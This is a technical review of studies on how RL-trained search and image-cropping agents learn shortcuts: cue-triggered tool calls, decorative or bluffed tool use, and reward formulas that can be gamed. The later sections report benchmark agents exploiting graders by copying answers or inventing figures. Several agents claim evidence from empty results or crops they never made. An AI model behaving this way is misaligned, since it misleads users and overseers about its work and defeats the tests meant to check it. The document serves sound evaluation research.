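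In the main runs, every factual question carried a cue and no mathematics question did. The three cues, each used in its own training run, were a label that imitates a web index entry ("WEB_INDEX_742"), the tag "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer inside answer tags.

The agent could learn to search when a question asks for a fact, or to search when it sees the cue. Both rules lead to the same searches and the same reward on all 1,000 training questions. When rollouts that search score above their group's average, GRPO makes searching more likely given the whole prompt, including the cue.

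To separate the two rules, Yang and colleagues gave the trained agent mathematics questions, each once with the cue and once without. Some came from DeepMath and others from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the training did not include. The measure is the difference in tool-call rate between the two versions:

$$\Delta_{\text{search}} = \hat{\pi}(\text{search} \mid \text{question, cue}) - \hat{\pi}(\text{search} \mid \text{question})$$

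where $\hat{\pi}$ is the observed rate. The question is the same in both versions, so any difference comes from the cue or from chance.

On GSM8K, the agent trained with the web-index label had a search rate of 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 points. The difference was only 0.1 points for the untrained model and 1.4 points for a model trained on the same questions without cues, so training with the label accounts for nearly 38 of the 39.2 points.

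| Cue in training | Test set | Search rate with cue | Search rate without cue | Difference | Difference after training without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 | +1.5 |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 | +1.8 |
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 | −0.3 |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 | +1.4 |
| "REFERENCE" | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 | +1.0 |
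| "REFERENCE" | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 | +1.4 |

It is unclear what these rates are shares of. Every accuracy in the paper is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 questions per test set, but a rate of 0.1% or 40.1% cannot be a share of 500 questions. The rates may be averages over several attempts, or shares of all tool calls. If they are shares of tool calls, an agent that seldom called tools could reach a high search rate with a few searches. The contrast with the control runs would still be large.

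The cue can affect search behaviour even when it is not perfectly reliable. Yang and colleagues used the answer-tag instruction as the cue and varied the share of cued training questions that were factual. On DeepMath, the difference in search rate was 21.7 points at 100%, 12.1 at 90% and 11.7 at 80%, but at most 2.1 at 70% or below. On GSM8K, it similarly fell from 8.4 points at 80% to zero at 70%. They describe this as a threshold effect, but its exact position is uncertain because they tested only one cue, with one run per level.

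A correlation above 80% is easy to create by accident. If a developer merges two question sets, each with its own prompt template, the template becomes a perfect cue for the type of question. Templates often contain instructions about answer tags.

This reward had no auxiliary terms, yet the agent still learned the shortcut, so removing such terms doesn't prevent shortcuts of this kind. The agent wasn't reward hacking, because the reward it earned in training was for correct answers.

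### Whether the shortcut cost any accuracy

A needless search can be harmless, because the agent can ignore the result and still answer correctly. Comparing accuracy with and without the cue shows how often the search was harmless. The comparison needs to include the untrained model, because a tag can change a model's answers before any training. The table gives accuracy with the cue minus accuracy without it, in percentage points.

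| Cue | Test set | Untrained model | Trained without cues | Trained with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | DeepMath | −3.6 | −5.2 | −8.6 |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | −1.0 | 0.0 | −11.8 |
| Web-index label | DeepMath | +0.2 | +2.6 | −0.6 |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | −3.4 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| "REFERENCE" | DeepMath | +0.8 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| "REFERENCE" | GSM8K | +0.8 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

If each set has 500 questions, the standard error of these differences is roughly 2 to 3 points, treating the two versions as independent samples. Only the 11.8-point loss is clearly different from the untrained model's result. The largest rise in searching, 39.2 points, came with a loss of 1.4 points, which is smaller than the untrained model's 3.4. That agent presumably ignored most of what it found. Its GSM8K accuracy was below the untrained model's both with the label (83.0% against 86.6%) and without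 it (84.4% against 90.0%), so any harm training did there was not specific to the cue.

The extra searches alone may not explain the 11.8-point loss. The search rate rose by only 9.5 points, so if it is the share of questions on which the agent searched, more than 2 points of the loss would remain even if every extra search had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The answer-tag instruction also appeared only on factual questions in training, so the agent may have learned to respond to it with less working, though Yang and colleagues do not test this.

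A tool can lower accuracy even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They repeated each question with a related but useless tool available, such as a look-up for astronomical data. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. In one case it had correctly named an anemometer, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were almost unaffected. Paturi and colleagues did not train the models, so their result doesn't show where the behaviour came from. But a small difference in tool-call rate is not enough to show that a misleading cue has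 no effect on an agent.

### Which cues the agent picked up

Yang and colleagues also tried three cues that suggest programming: the header of a notebook cell, the line that opens a Python script, and the tag "CODE". They attached these to the mathematics questions and tested for needless Python calls on factual ones. To separate a cue's meaning from the task it accompanied, they then swapped the two sets of cues, giving four combinations.

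| Cue suggests | Attached to factual questions in training | Attached to mathematics questions in training |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Search rate on mathematics rose by 7.7 to 39.2 points | Python rate on factual questions changed by −1.2 to +2.2 points |
| Programming | Search rate on mathematics rose by 0 to 3.5 points | Python rate on factual questions changed by −0.3 to +5.2 points |

The 5.2-point difference in the last cell is not evidence of a shortcut, because models trained without cues showed differences of up to 5.3 points. The 3.5-point difference, from the notebook header on DeepMath, is harder to dismiss, because a model trained without cues searched 2.2 points less when it saw the header, so the two models differ by 5.7 points. Even so, the programming cues had far less effect than the search cues on the same factual questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut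 is stronger when the cue's meaning fits the tool.

A later experiment on a different task supports this but also shows that meaningless cues are not safe. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to rate image quality without tools, and added a cue to every prompt. In one version, the cue agreed with human ratings on about 90% of training images. In the control, they shuffled the same cues at random. They measured how much the cue alone changed the model's rating of the same image.

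| Cue | Untrained | Trained with a predictive cue | Trained with a shuffled cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Neutral sentence, eight times or once | −0.03 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| "Good" or "bad" source | 0.24 | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| Preliminary rating of 4.5 or 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.37 | 0.01 |

The cues that state a quality had the largest effect, but repeating a neutral sentence still moved ratings by 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Thirty training steps on 1,000 questions may have been too few for Yang and colleagues' agent to learn a mismatched cue.

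Li and colleagues also show that an ordinary test can fail to reveal a shortcut. When the cues in the test set agreed with the human ratings, as in training, the model with the source cue had a rank correlation of 0.881, against 0.823 for its control. When they reversed the cues, the cue model's correlation fell to −0.027, while the control's stayed at 0.819. A model that relies on the cue can therefore score higher on a held-out set that shares the training data's correlation.

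A request can also misleadingly match a tool without any planted text. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on requests that the available tool could not fulfil. One request is about a PlayStation game on sale in Canada, while the tool checks games for the Nintendo Switch. The request still supplies a title and a region, which are among the tool's parameters. Models called such tools in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases, compared with less than 0.2% when the researchers paired requests with tools at random. Replacing one of the tool's parameters with another that the request didn't supply cut these calls by 58% in one model and 83% in another. An evaluation that pairs requests with random tools will therefore greatly overstate how well a model avoids calling irrelevant tools.

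### The claim about competence

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to how well the agent learned each one. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between about 45% and 50%. They infer that an agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool reliably, and suggest that agents may become more susceptible to such cues as they improve.

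The first part is plausible because GRPO can link searching to a cue only if it reinforces searching at all. But this reason concerns how much training changed the agent's tool use, which may be very little for a highly competent agent. If the agent answers every training question correctly in every rollout, all the advantages are zero and it learns no shortcut from the outcome term.

Before training, the model already solved about 58% of the DeepMath test questions and 90% of GSM8K. The programming cues may have had no effect because using Python made little difference to whether a rollout succeeded, so training did not reinforce it.

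The claim also rests on one task where the agent improved and one where it didn't, each with a different tool, and on a single run per cue. Measuring the cue difference at several points in training would show whether it grows with accuracy. A more demanding test would be to train the agent on problems it learns to solve with Python and check whether the programming cues start to work.

Other studies of needless tool use have mixed results. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on tool-use tasks and tested it every 100 steps with requests that it had no suitable tool for. It invented missing tools and misused irrelevant ones more often as its reward rose. But the same happened when they trained it on GSM8K without any tools, which doesn't fit the idea that an agent must learn to use a tool before it misuses it. When they switched on step-by-step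 thinking in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, without changing its parameters, failures with an irrelevant tool rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports more needless searching in complex reasoning models.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found the reverse among some of the strongest models. On GSM8K questions that each model could usually solve unaided, leading commercial and open models averaged 0.53 tool calls per question, compared with 0.86 for smaller open models. Models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools averaged 1.42, which Zeng and colleagues take as a sign that such training may worsen overuse. Most of that gap comes from one model, ReTool-32B, which averaged 3.09 calls, and without it the group's average is 0.87.

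### Removing the shortcut

The simplest fix is to break the correlation in the data. In Li and colleagues' controls, a model trained with shuffled cues barely responded to them, including the preliminary rating, which had moved the untrained model by 0.82 points. The answer-tag instruction had little effect on Yang and colleagues' agent when the instruction was as common on mathematics questions as on factual ones. This approach needs no extra reward term, but developers can only shuffle cues that they know about.

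Yang and colleagues instead penalise needless calls, whatever prompted them. GPT-5 Nano reads the question, the type of tool and what the agent sent to it, then decides whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. The reward becomes

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,m$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the number of calls that the judge finds unnecessary. This makes the reward composite. A correct answer with two such calls scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with none, and with three it scores −0.5.

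A penalty this large is a problem if the judge is sometimes wrong. Suppose the agent succeeds at a rate $q_s$ when it makes $n$ useful searches and $q_0$ when it makes none, and the judge wrongly rejects a share $e$ of those searches. Searching increases the expected reward only if

$$q_s - q_0 > 0.5\,e\,n$$

Accuracy on the factual validation questions rose by about 30 points during training. If searching improves accuracy by that much, a single search is still worthwhile unless the judge wrongly rejects more than 60% of such searches. For a question that needs four searches, the limit is 15%.

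The judge is likely to make errors because its standard is a "competent model" rather than the agent itself. *ToolVision* points out that one model may need a tool for a question that a stronger model can answer directly. A judge could therefore penalise a 7-billion-parameter agent for looking up a fact that the judge can recall without a tool. The judge's instructions also count double-checking as unnecessary, so the agent loses reward for verifying an uncertain answer.

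*SAAS* (2026) compares the agent's own correct rollouts with search switched on and off, rather than using a fixed standard, and repeats the comparison as the agent changes. It also trains reasoning before regulating search, because too much pressure against searching can itself lead to reward hacking. Zeng and colleagues use many samples per question to estimate what the model can do, and use that estimate to balance correctness against the number of tool calls. On mathematics, this reduced tool use by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy.

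Yang and colleagues' penalty reduced the search rate on mathematics to between 0 and 0.3%, with or without the cue. They write that accuracy matched or exceeded that of the model trained without cues. This is roughly right, although on DeepMath questions with the web-index label, the model trained with the penalty scored 55.2% and the model trained without cues scored 59.0%, a gap that could be chance.

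But they give these results only for mathematics, where the agent has no reason to search. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would produce the same search rates, and perhaps the same accuracy. Suppressing tool calls can reduce accuracy. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a change of prompt cut a 32-billion-parameter model's tool calls from about 1,800 to 58 and its accuracy from 89.4% to 70.1%. A 4-billion-parameter model went from about 2,000 calls to 13 with almost no loss of accuracy, so the effect has to be measured for each agent. The missing figures for this agent are its search rate and accuracy on factual questions after training with the penalty.

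## Tests that corrupt what the tool returned

Researchers can test whether an agent uses what a tool returns by changing the returned content. If an agent relies on a search result, replacing it with an unrelated passage should change the agent's reasoning or answer. If nothing changes, the call probably contributed nothing, like the repeated search for Jed Hoyer's birth date in *Search-R1*.

Neither result of such a test is conclusive. An agent may keep its answer because it ignored the tool or because it noticed the damage and found the answer another way. Its reasoning and next action help distinguish these cases, since an agent that noticed the damage will often try again. A changed answer shows that the agent depended on the tool's output, but that output may not make the agent more accurate. *See2Think* (2026), which tested four multimodal models on visual problems, found that an intermediate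 image can have little direct benefit for a model but still strongly affect its decisions when corrupted. To find out whether the tool helps, researchers also have to compare accuracy with and without it.

### Tool-call hacking in search agents

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PoU*, introduced the term tool-call hacking for agents that raise their reward with superficially correct tool calls, without genuinely using the evidence that the calls return. They look for two signs of it, reliance on a narrow set of tools and reasoning that doesn't depend on what the agent retrieved. Only the second matches their definition, because an agent can rely on one tool and still use what it returns.

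They trace the problem to rewards that depend mainly on outcomes, which make it hard to observe whether the agent used its evidence. Retrieval is more prone to this problem than code execution. Broken code usually produces an error, and a model can seldom predict the result of a long calculation, so a right answer is fairly good evidence that it used the output. A search engine returns something plausible for almost any query, and the model may have learned the answer in training, so a right answer is much weaker evidence that the search mattered.

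Ma and colleagues' main evidence concerns DeepResearcher, a search agent trained with format and answer rewards. It could search the web and open pages in a browser. They trained a second version, DeepResearcher+, with the same data and settings but added a knowledge graph (a database of facts about entities) as a tool. They then counted tool calls on 1,000 questions from seven test sets.

Tool-use entropy expresses how evenly an agent spreads its calls:

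$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of calls that go to tool $k$. It is 0 if every call goes to one tool, and about 1.58 bits if three tools get equal shares. The last column of the table follows from the call shares.

| Agent | Web search | Knowledge graph | Browser | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 88.4% | Not available | 11.6% | 0.52 |
| DeepResearcher+ | 94.6% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 0.36 |
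| Agent trained with Proof-of-Use | 51.8% | 27.5% | 20.7% | 1.47 |

Entropy fell after the tool set grew, which is odd if the new tool was useful. Ma and colleagues explain that once one tool earns reward early in training, the agent keeps calling it and never learns what the others are for. That is plausible, but it describes poor exploration rather than reward hacking. Web search may also have been the best tool for these questions, particularly if the search results often contained the answer and the agent didn't need to open the page. Entropy also can't show whether the agent used any result, because an agent that called tools at random and ignored what they returned would have the highest possible entropy.

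Their more informative finding is that DeepResearcher used much the same mix of tools when they changed the tool set and how relevant the tools were to the task. An agent that chose web search because it was the best tool should switch when it no longer is.

Ma and colleagues also replaced what a tool returned with the single word "content", keeping the surrounding structure. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and would now check something else. The agent trained with Proof-of-Use, Ma and colleagues' own method, wrote that it had found nothing relevant and would try another tool.

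The example is striking, but the paper prints only one reasoning step for each agent and gives no rates to support its claim that the contrast held across questions and steps. The example also shows only that DeepResearcher can bluff when a result is empty. It may still read results that have content. The other agent also had an advantage, because its format required a verdict on every result and its reward depended on how that verdict responded to altered evidence.

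### The Proof-of-Use reward

Proof-of-Use tries to make the use of evidence visible so that a program can reward it. After each tool call, the agent must say whether the result was helpful ("yes" or "no") and cite the passages it relies on. The formulas here come from the original October 2025 version, which Ma and colleagues later revised.

The first term, $R_{\text{cite}}$, checks citations. A step scores +1 if its tags parse, the cited passages exist, and the verdict agrees with the citations (a "yes" has a citation and a "no" has none). Otherwise it scores −1. $R_{\text{cite}}$ is the average score over all steps after the first, or 0 if the agent never calls a tool.

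The second term measures sensitivity to altered evidence. The program picks one step with valid citations and records the probability $q$ that the agent gives to "yes". If the agent found the result helpful, the program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text, which should lower that probability. If the agent found it unhelpful, the program replaces one returned document with a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant, which should raise it. With $q'$ as the new probability, the term is

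$$R_{\text{sens}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the verdict was "yes"} \\ q' - q & \text{if the verdict was "no"} \end{cases}$$

The third term scores the answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, judges whether the answer can reasonably be derived from the cited passages and gives a support score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The program averages this with the answer's F1 score, and then averages all three terms:

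$$R_{\text{answer}} = \frac{R_{\text{support}} + F_1}{2}, \qquad R = \frac{R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{sens}} + R_{\text{answer}}}{3}$$

A rollout with invalid formatting gets −1 instead.

Correctness therefore has little weight. Raising F1 from 0 to 1 adds a sixth of a point to the total, while going from invalid to valid citations adds two-thirds of a point. The table shows the reward for five rollouts, assuming that the sensitivity term is 0 if the agent made no calls and that the judge finds no support if the agent cited nothing.

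| Rollout | Citations | Sensitivity | Support | F1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, supported by cited passages | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Wrong answer, supported by cited passages | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Right answer from memory after a search marked "not helpful" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answer after a search marked "not helpful" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Right answer from memory, no search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |

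A step marked "not helpful" with no citation earns full citation credit. An agent that already knows the answer can therefore triple its reward by making one search and marking the result "not helpful". The reward is intended to prevent tool-call hacking, but it encourages this decorative call. A wrong answer after such a search also scores higher than a right answer without a search.

Making the answer term depend more on correctness would only partly help. If $R_{\text{answer}}$ consisted of F1 alone, the reward for the supported wrong answer would fall from 0.80 to 0.63. But the dismissed search would still add 0.33, because that reward comes from the citation term.

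The sensitivity term also tests the wrong thing, because it measures whether altered evidence changes the agent's verdict on the evidence, not whether it changes the answer. An agent could learn to label relevant passages correctly and still answer from memory. After a "no" verdict, the term even rewards the agent for accepting a passage that looks relevant but may be false.

None of this shows that the agent learned these exploits in training. Good evidence and right answers usually go together, and the agent had learned from worked examples to retrieve before answering. The support score also gives it an incentive to cite passages that bear on its answer. Ma and colleagues found that without the support score, training became unstable and collapsed late in the run. Altering two steps per rollout instead of one made training more stable, and it ended at a higher level.

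### How the trained agent performed

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two sets of questions that mostly need several searches. They then tested it on 512 other questions from each set. The table gives F1 and the share of answers that a language model judged correct.

| Agent | HotpotQA, F1 | HotpotQA, judged correct | 2WikiMultiHopQA, F1 | 2WikiMultiHopQA, judged correct |
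|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, base model | 55.9 | 63.0 | 44.6 | 47.9 |
| DeepResearcher | 52.8 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 66.6 |
| Proof-of-Use | 53.0 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 76.8 |

On HotpotQA, the Proof-of-Use agent's lead over DeepResearcher is well within what chance could produce, and *Search-R1*'s agent has the higher F1. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the lead of about 10 points in judged accuracy is more than three standard errors if both agents answered 512 questions. But the Proof-of-Use agent could also query a knowledge graph built from Wikidata and Wikipedia, and 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions come partly from Wikidata. The extra tool could explain much of that gap.

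DeepResearcher+ is a fairer comparison because it had a knowledge graph too. Ma and colleagues compared the agents on two sets of biomedical questions, with a search tool for biomedical papers that the agents had not used in training.

| Agent | BioASQ | PQArefEval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 38.9 | 42.1 |
| DeepResearcher+ | 37.1 | 42.4 |
| Proof-of-Use | 45.6 | 48.7 |

They write that DeepResearcher+ did notably worse than DeepResearcher on both sets, but it actually scored slightly higher on PQArefEval. The Proof-of-Use agent leads by 6 to 9 points. However, the tool may not have been entirely new to it, because before reinforcement learning it learned from worked examples by GPT-5 that included simulated calls to a local search tool.

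Those fine-tuning examples make it hard to credit the reward for the gains. They taught the agent to retrieve from several sources, judge the results and cite them, which could also explain its balanced mix of tools. The training updates also included the cited passages, whereas *Search-R1* excluded all retrieved text. Comparing the final agent with the same model after fine-tuning alone separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the examples. Isolating the effect of the reward also requires training the fine-tuned model with only format and answer rewards.

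### Agents that crop images

Agents that work with images allow cleaner tests, because researchers often know exactly where the evidence is. These agents can crop and enlarge part of a picture. Researchers often test them on V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small objects in large pictures.

Some developers reward cropping because agents otherwise give it up. *Pixel Reasoner* (2025) describes a "learning trap", in which a model that reasons well in text but handles image operations badly never practises them enough to improve. It adds a curiosity bonus for using image operations on questions where the model rarely uses them. *DeepEyes* (2025) uses rewards and selected training data to encourage successful rollouts with crops, without first training the model on worked examples. Like other tool bonuses, a cropping bonus can't distinguish a crop that helped from one that didn't, even if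 it is given only for right answers.

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked whether the crops showed what the question was about. For each right answer on V*, they gave the question and the crops to GPT-4o and counted the tool use as faithful if any crop contained a relevant object. Tool use was faithful for 57% of DeepEyes's right answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's, compared with about 80% for their own agent, CodeV. On HRBench-8K, which has larger pictures, CodeV answered 71.3% of questions correctly, but only 13.3% of questions had both a correct answer and a relevant crop.

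They also tested Thyme, an agent that called a visual tool in fewer than 10% of its rollouts and often reasoned about a "cropped image" it hadn't made. This resembles DeepResearcher's claim to have found information in an empty result, except that Thyme hadn't called a tool.

### Replacing the crops

An agent can obtain a relevant crop and still not use it, so Hou and colleagues also corrupted the crops on V* and let the agents continue. In one version, they replaced each crop with a random one from elsewhere in the picture. The table gives the share of questions on which this changed each part of the agent's behaviour.

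| Agent | Reasoning changed | Next tool action changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 28.3% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| DeepEyes | 5.2% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| CodeV | 82.7% | 44.5% | 8.9% |

DeepEyes carried on almost exactly as before. CodeV usually changed its reasoning and often its next action, which Hou and colleagues take as evidence that it relies on its tools. The answers support this much less strongly. CodeV changed 17 of its 191 answers (8.9%) and DeepEyes changed 10, a difference that could be chance. Hou and colleagues explain that CodeV often switched to reasoning in text or answered directly. The agents still had the original picture, so they could often manage without the crop.

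In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of corrupting an agent's image crops and corrupting its written reasoning. They replaced the crops with regions that barely overlapped the originals and, in a separate test, had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the reasoning. They also measured how often GPT-4o answered correctly when given only the crops. SCCM in the table is their own agent, trained with a reward for informative crops.

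| Agent | Accuracy change, wrong crops | Accuracy change, mistakes in text | Crops sufficient to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.0 ($p$ = 0.69) | −13.1 | 59.4% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.6 ($p$ = 0.38) | −8.2 | 41.0% |
| SCCM | −3.7 ($p$ = 0.02) | −17.8 | 75.9% |

DeepEyes's crops contained enough information to answer more than half the questions, yet replacing them reduced its correct answers by only two out of 191. Even SCCM lost only seven, and its 1.7-point drop on HRBench-8K was not statistically significant.

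This test may underestimate how much the crops matter, because Liu and colleagues kept the written reasoning fixed when they replaced the crops. If the agent had already described an early crop in words, it could still take the answer from that description. The large effect of mistakes in the text would then partly reflect information that first came from the crops. Letting the agent write new reasoning after the replacement, as Hou and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

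### Whether the agent reads the crop correctly

An agent can react to a crop without understanding it. To test for this, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced the agent's first crop on V* with either a crop centred on the target or a random crop that excluded the target. They then checked whether the agent's next reasoning step correctly stated that the target was visible or absent. FaithTWI is their own agent.

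| Agent | Denied a target that was there | Claimed a target that wasn't there | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTWI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes nearly always answered that the target was present and CodeV nearly always answered that it was absent, so neither scored much above chance. CodeV would have scored almost perfectly if the test had used only wrong crops, as would DeepEyes if it had used only correct ones.

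CodeV's reasoning changed when Hou and colleagues replaced its crops, but this sensitivity to corruption doesn't mean it had read the original crops correctly. In a further test with its own first crops, CodeV denied seeing the target in 84.1% of those that contained it.

Zhao and colleagues also found that access to tools raised accuracy by at most 3 points on V* and HRBench-8K, even though DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV called the tools on more than 94% of questions. Access lowered accuracy for DeepEyes on V* and for Pixel-Reasoner on HRBench-8K.

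### What different rewards taught the agents

Liu and colleagues trained agents from the same starting model with different rewards, which gives better evidence about causes than comparing finished agents. With *Pixel Reasoner*'s curiosity bonus, the share of questions for which the crops contained enough information to answer collapsed during training. The agent could earn the bonus with uninformative crops and get the answer by other means. *Pixelis* (2026) found a related problem over three runs per setting. A curiosity bonus alone increased the rate of image operations, but the agent kept switching between tools and its sequences of operations became less stable. Adding a light penalty and a reward for coherent sequences corrected this.

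Paying for good crops is safer than paying for any crop, but it can also be exploited. The reward for SCCM is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, s\, m$$

where $s$ is 1 if a separate model can answer correctly from the crops alone and 0 otherwise. The factor $m$ is the group's average amount of cropped image divided by the rollout's own amount, so smaller crops earn more. When Liu and colleagues left out $m$, the agent made many calls and cropped huge regions, sometimes the whole picture, since a crop of everything is always sufficient. With $m$ included, it settled at one call per question.

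CodeV's reward adds a tool score to the accuracy score. A language model judges whether each tool output contains useful evidence for the question, and the tool score is the average of these judgements, so the agent can't raise it just by making more calls. When accuracy was the only reward, the agent gradually shifted towards reasoning in text. Adding the tool score raised the agent's average on perception benchmarks from 67.5 to 69.7 and on reasoning benchmarks from 51.2 to 54.2.

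But the judge receives only the question and the tool's output, not what the agent writes next. The agent is therefore rewarded for producing the right crop whether or not it reads it. This is consistent with CodeV's tendency to crop the right region and then deny seeing the target. Hou and colleagues' measure of faithful crops can't detect this failure because it is nearly the same check as the reward.

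### Training questions that don't need the tool

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training questions are the cause. If an agent can answer from the whole picture, it earns the same reward whether or not it reads the crop. They repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the agent as it progressed. Its accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, so it needed the crops less and less. Over the same period, it went from claiming to see an absent target 51.7% of the time to 100%. The two trends fit the explanation but don't establish it, and the agent was already making false claims about half the time at the start.

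FaithTWI was trained on questions written about small details. A question was kept only if the correct crop improved the current model's accuracy on it, and this selection was repeated as the model changed. The reward also included a bonus for answering correctly without tools when the model could already do so reliably. The final agent scored 77.3% on HRBench-8K with tools and 71.5% without them, so its crops contributed to its answers.

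The bonus and the selection have to be used together. With the bonus but no selection, the agent's tool use fell below 1% by step 24, and its accuracy on HRBench-8K ended at 71.5%.

Their tests give less support to the idea that question selection made the agent read its crops more accurately. Before reinforcement learning, FaithTWI learned from about 1,000 worked examples, some showing how to recover from a crop that missed the target. Without those examples, it claimed to see absent targets 96.3% of the time, even though it still trained on the selected questions. When Zhao and colleagues kept the examples but removed both the selection and the bonus, the rate was only 7.4%, compared with 2.2% for the full method.

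## Evaluations of released models

Companies rarely publish the rewards they use to train commercial models, so outsiders can't work out what behaviour the reward formula allows or retrain the model with one term changed. They can only test the finished model and count how often it cheats, misreports what its tools did or calls tools it doesn't need. These tests cover much stronger models than most of the training experiments do, but they can't show which reward term caused a behaviour.

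Most of the tests for cheating measure whether an agent exploits a scorer to get credit for work it didn't do, not whether it collects reward from a format or tool term. These tests would probably have found nothing wrong with Verma's search agent, which, as far as Verma's record shows, read no hidden files and changed no tests.

### Shortcuts in multi-step tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through server logs and speeding up a program. The agents could run commands and Python code and read and write files. Every task had an honest solution, but the workspace also contained things an agent could misuse, such as grading scripts and files with information about the answers. Thaman modelled this on common practice in public benchmarks.

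A program outside the workspace checked the final output, and separate rules searched the run's log for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative. In one case, an agent copied precomputed answers it had found instead of doing the log analysis. In another, an agent found that a checker tested only whether a report had the required fields, and filled them with plausible invented figures. Among models with visible reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut would save time.

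The table gives results for nine of the models. The hard versions have more data, more distractions and tighter limits, but the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
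| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the hard tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. A model that scores 0% on the standard tasks may therefore still cheat when honest work gets harder. It may also cheat occasionally on the standard tasks, since the 95% interval for a rate of 0% reaches 1.3%.

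The rules may also have missed some exploits. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no exploits, but a sample that small could easily contain none even if several per cent of unflagged runs had exploits. An error of that size would be small for o3 but large for a model with a measured rate below 1%.

Thaman also joined up to seven tasks into chains, in which later tasks need the output of earlier ones. Exploit rates were low in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task, which is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can't verify its own work. But chains of small, simple tasks showed a similar trend at lower rates, which suggests that length matters too. Each of the 13 models attempted only five chains of each length, so the average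 exploit rate of 8.1% for five-task chains amounts to about five chains out of 65.

### Closing off the shortcuts

Thaman then changed the environment in four ways and measured each change separately before combining them.

| Change | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Restricted access to files | 4.1% |
| Stricter output checks and protected grading files | 3.8% |
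| All four | 0.8% |

Task success fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the agents could evidently do most of the tasks without cheating. But the changes removed opportunities to cheat, and the result doesn't show that the models had become less inclined to do so.

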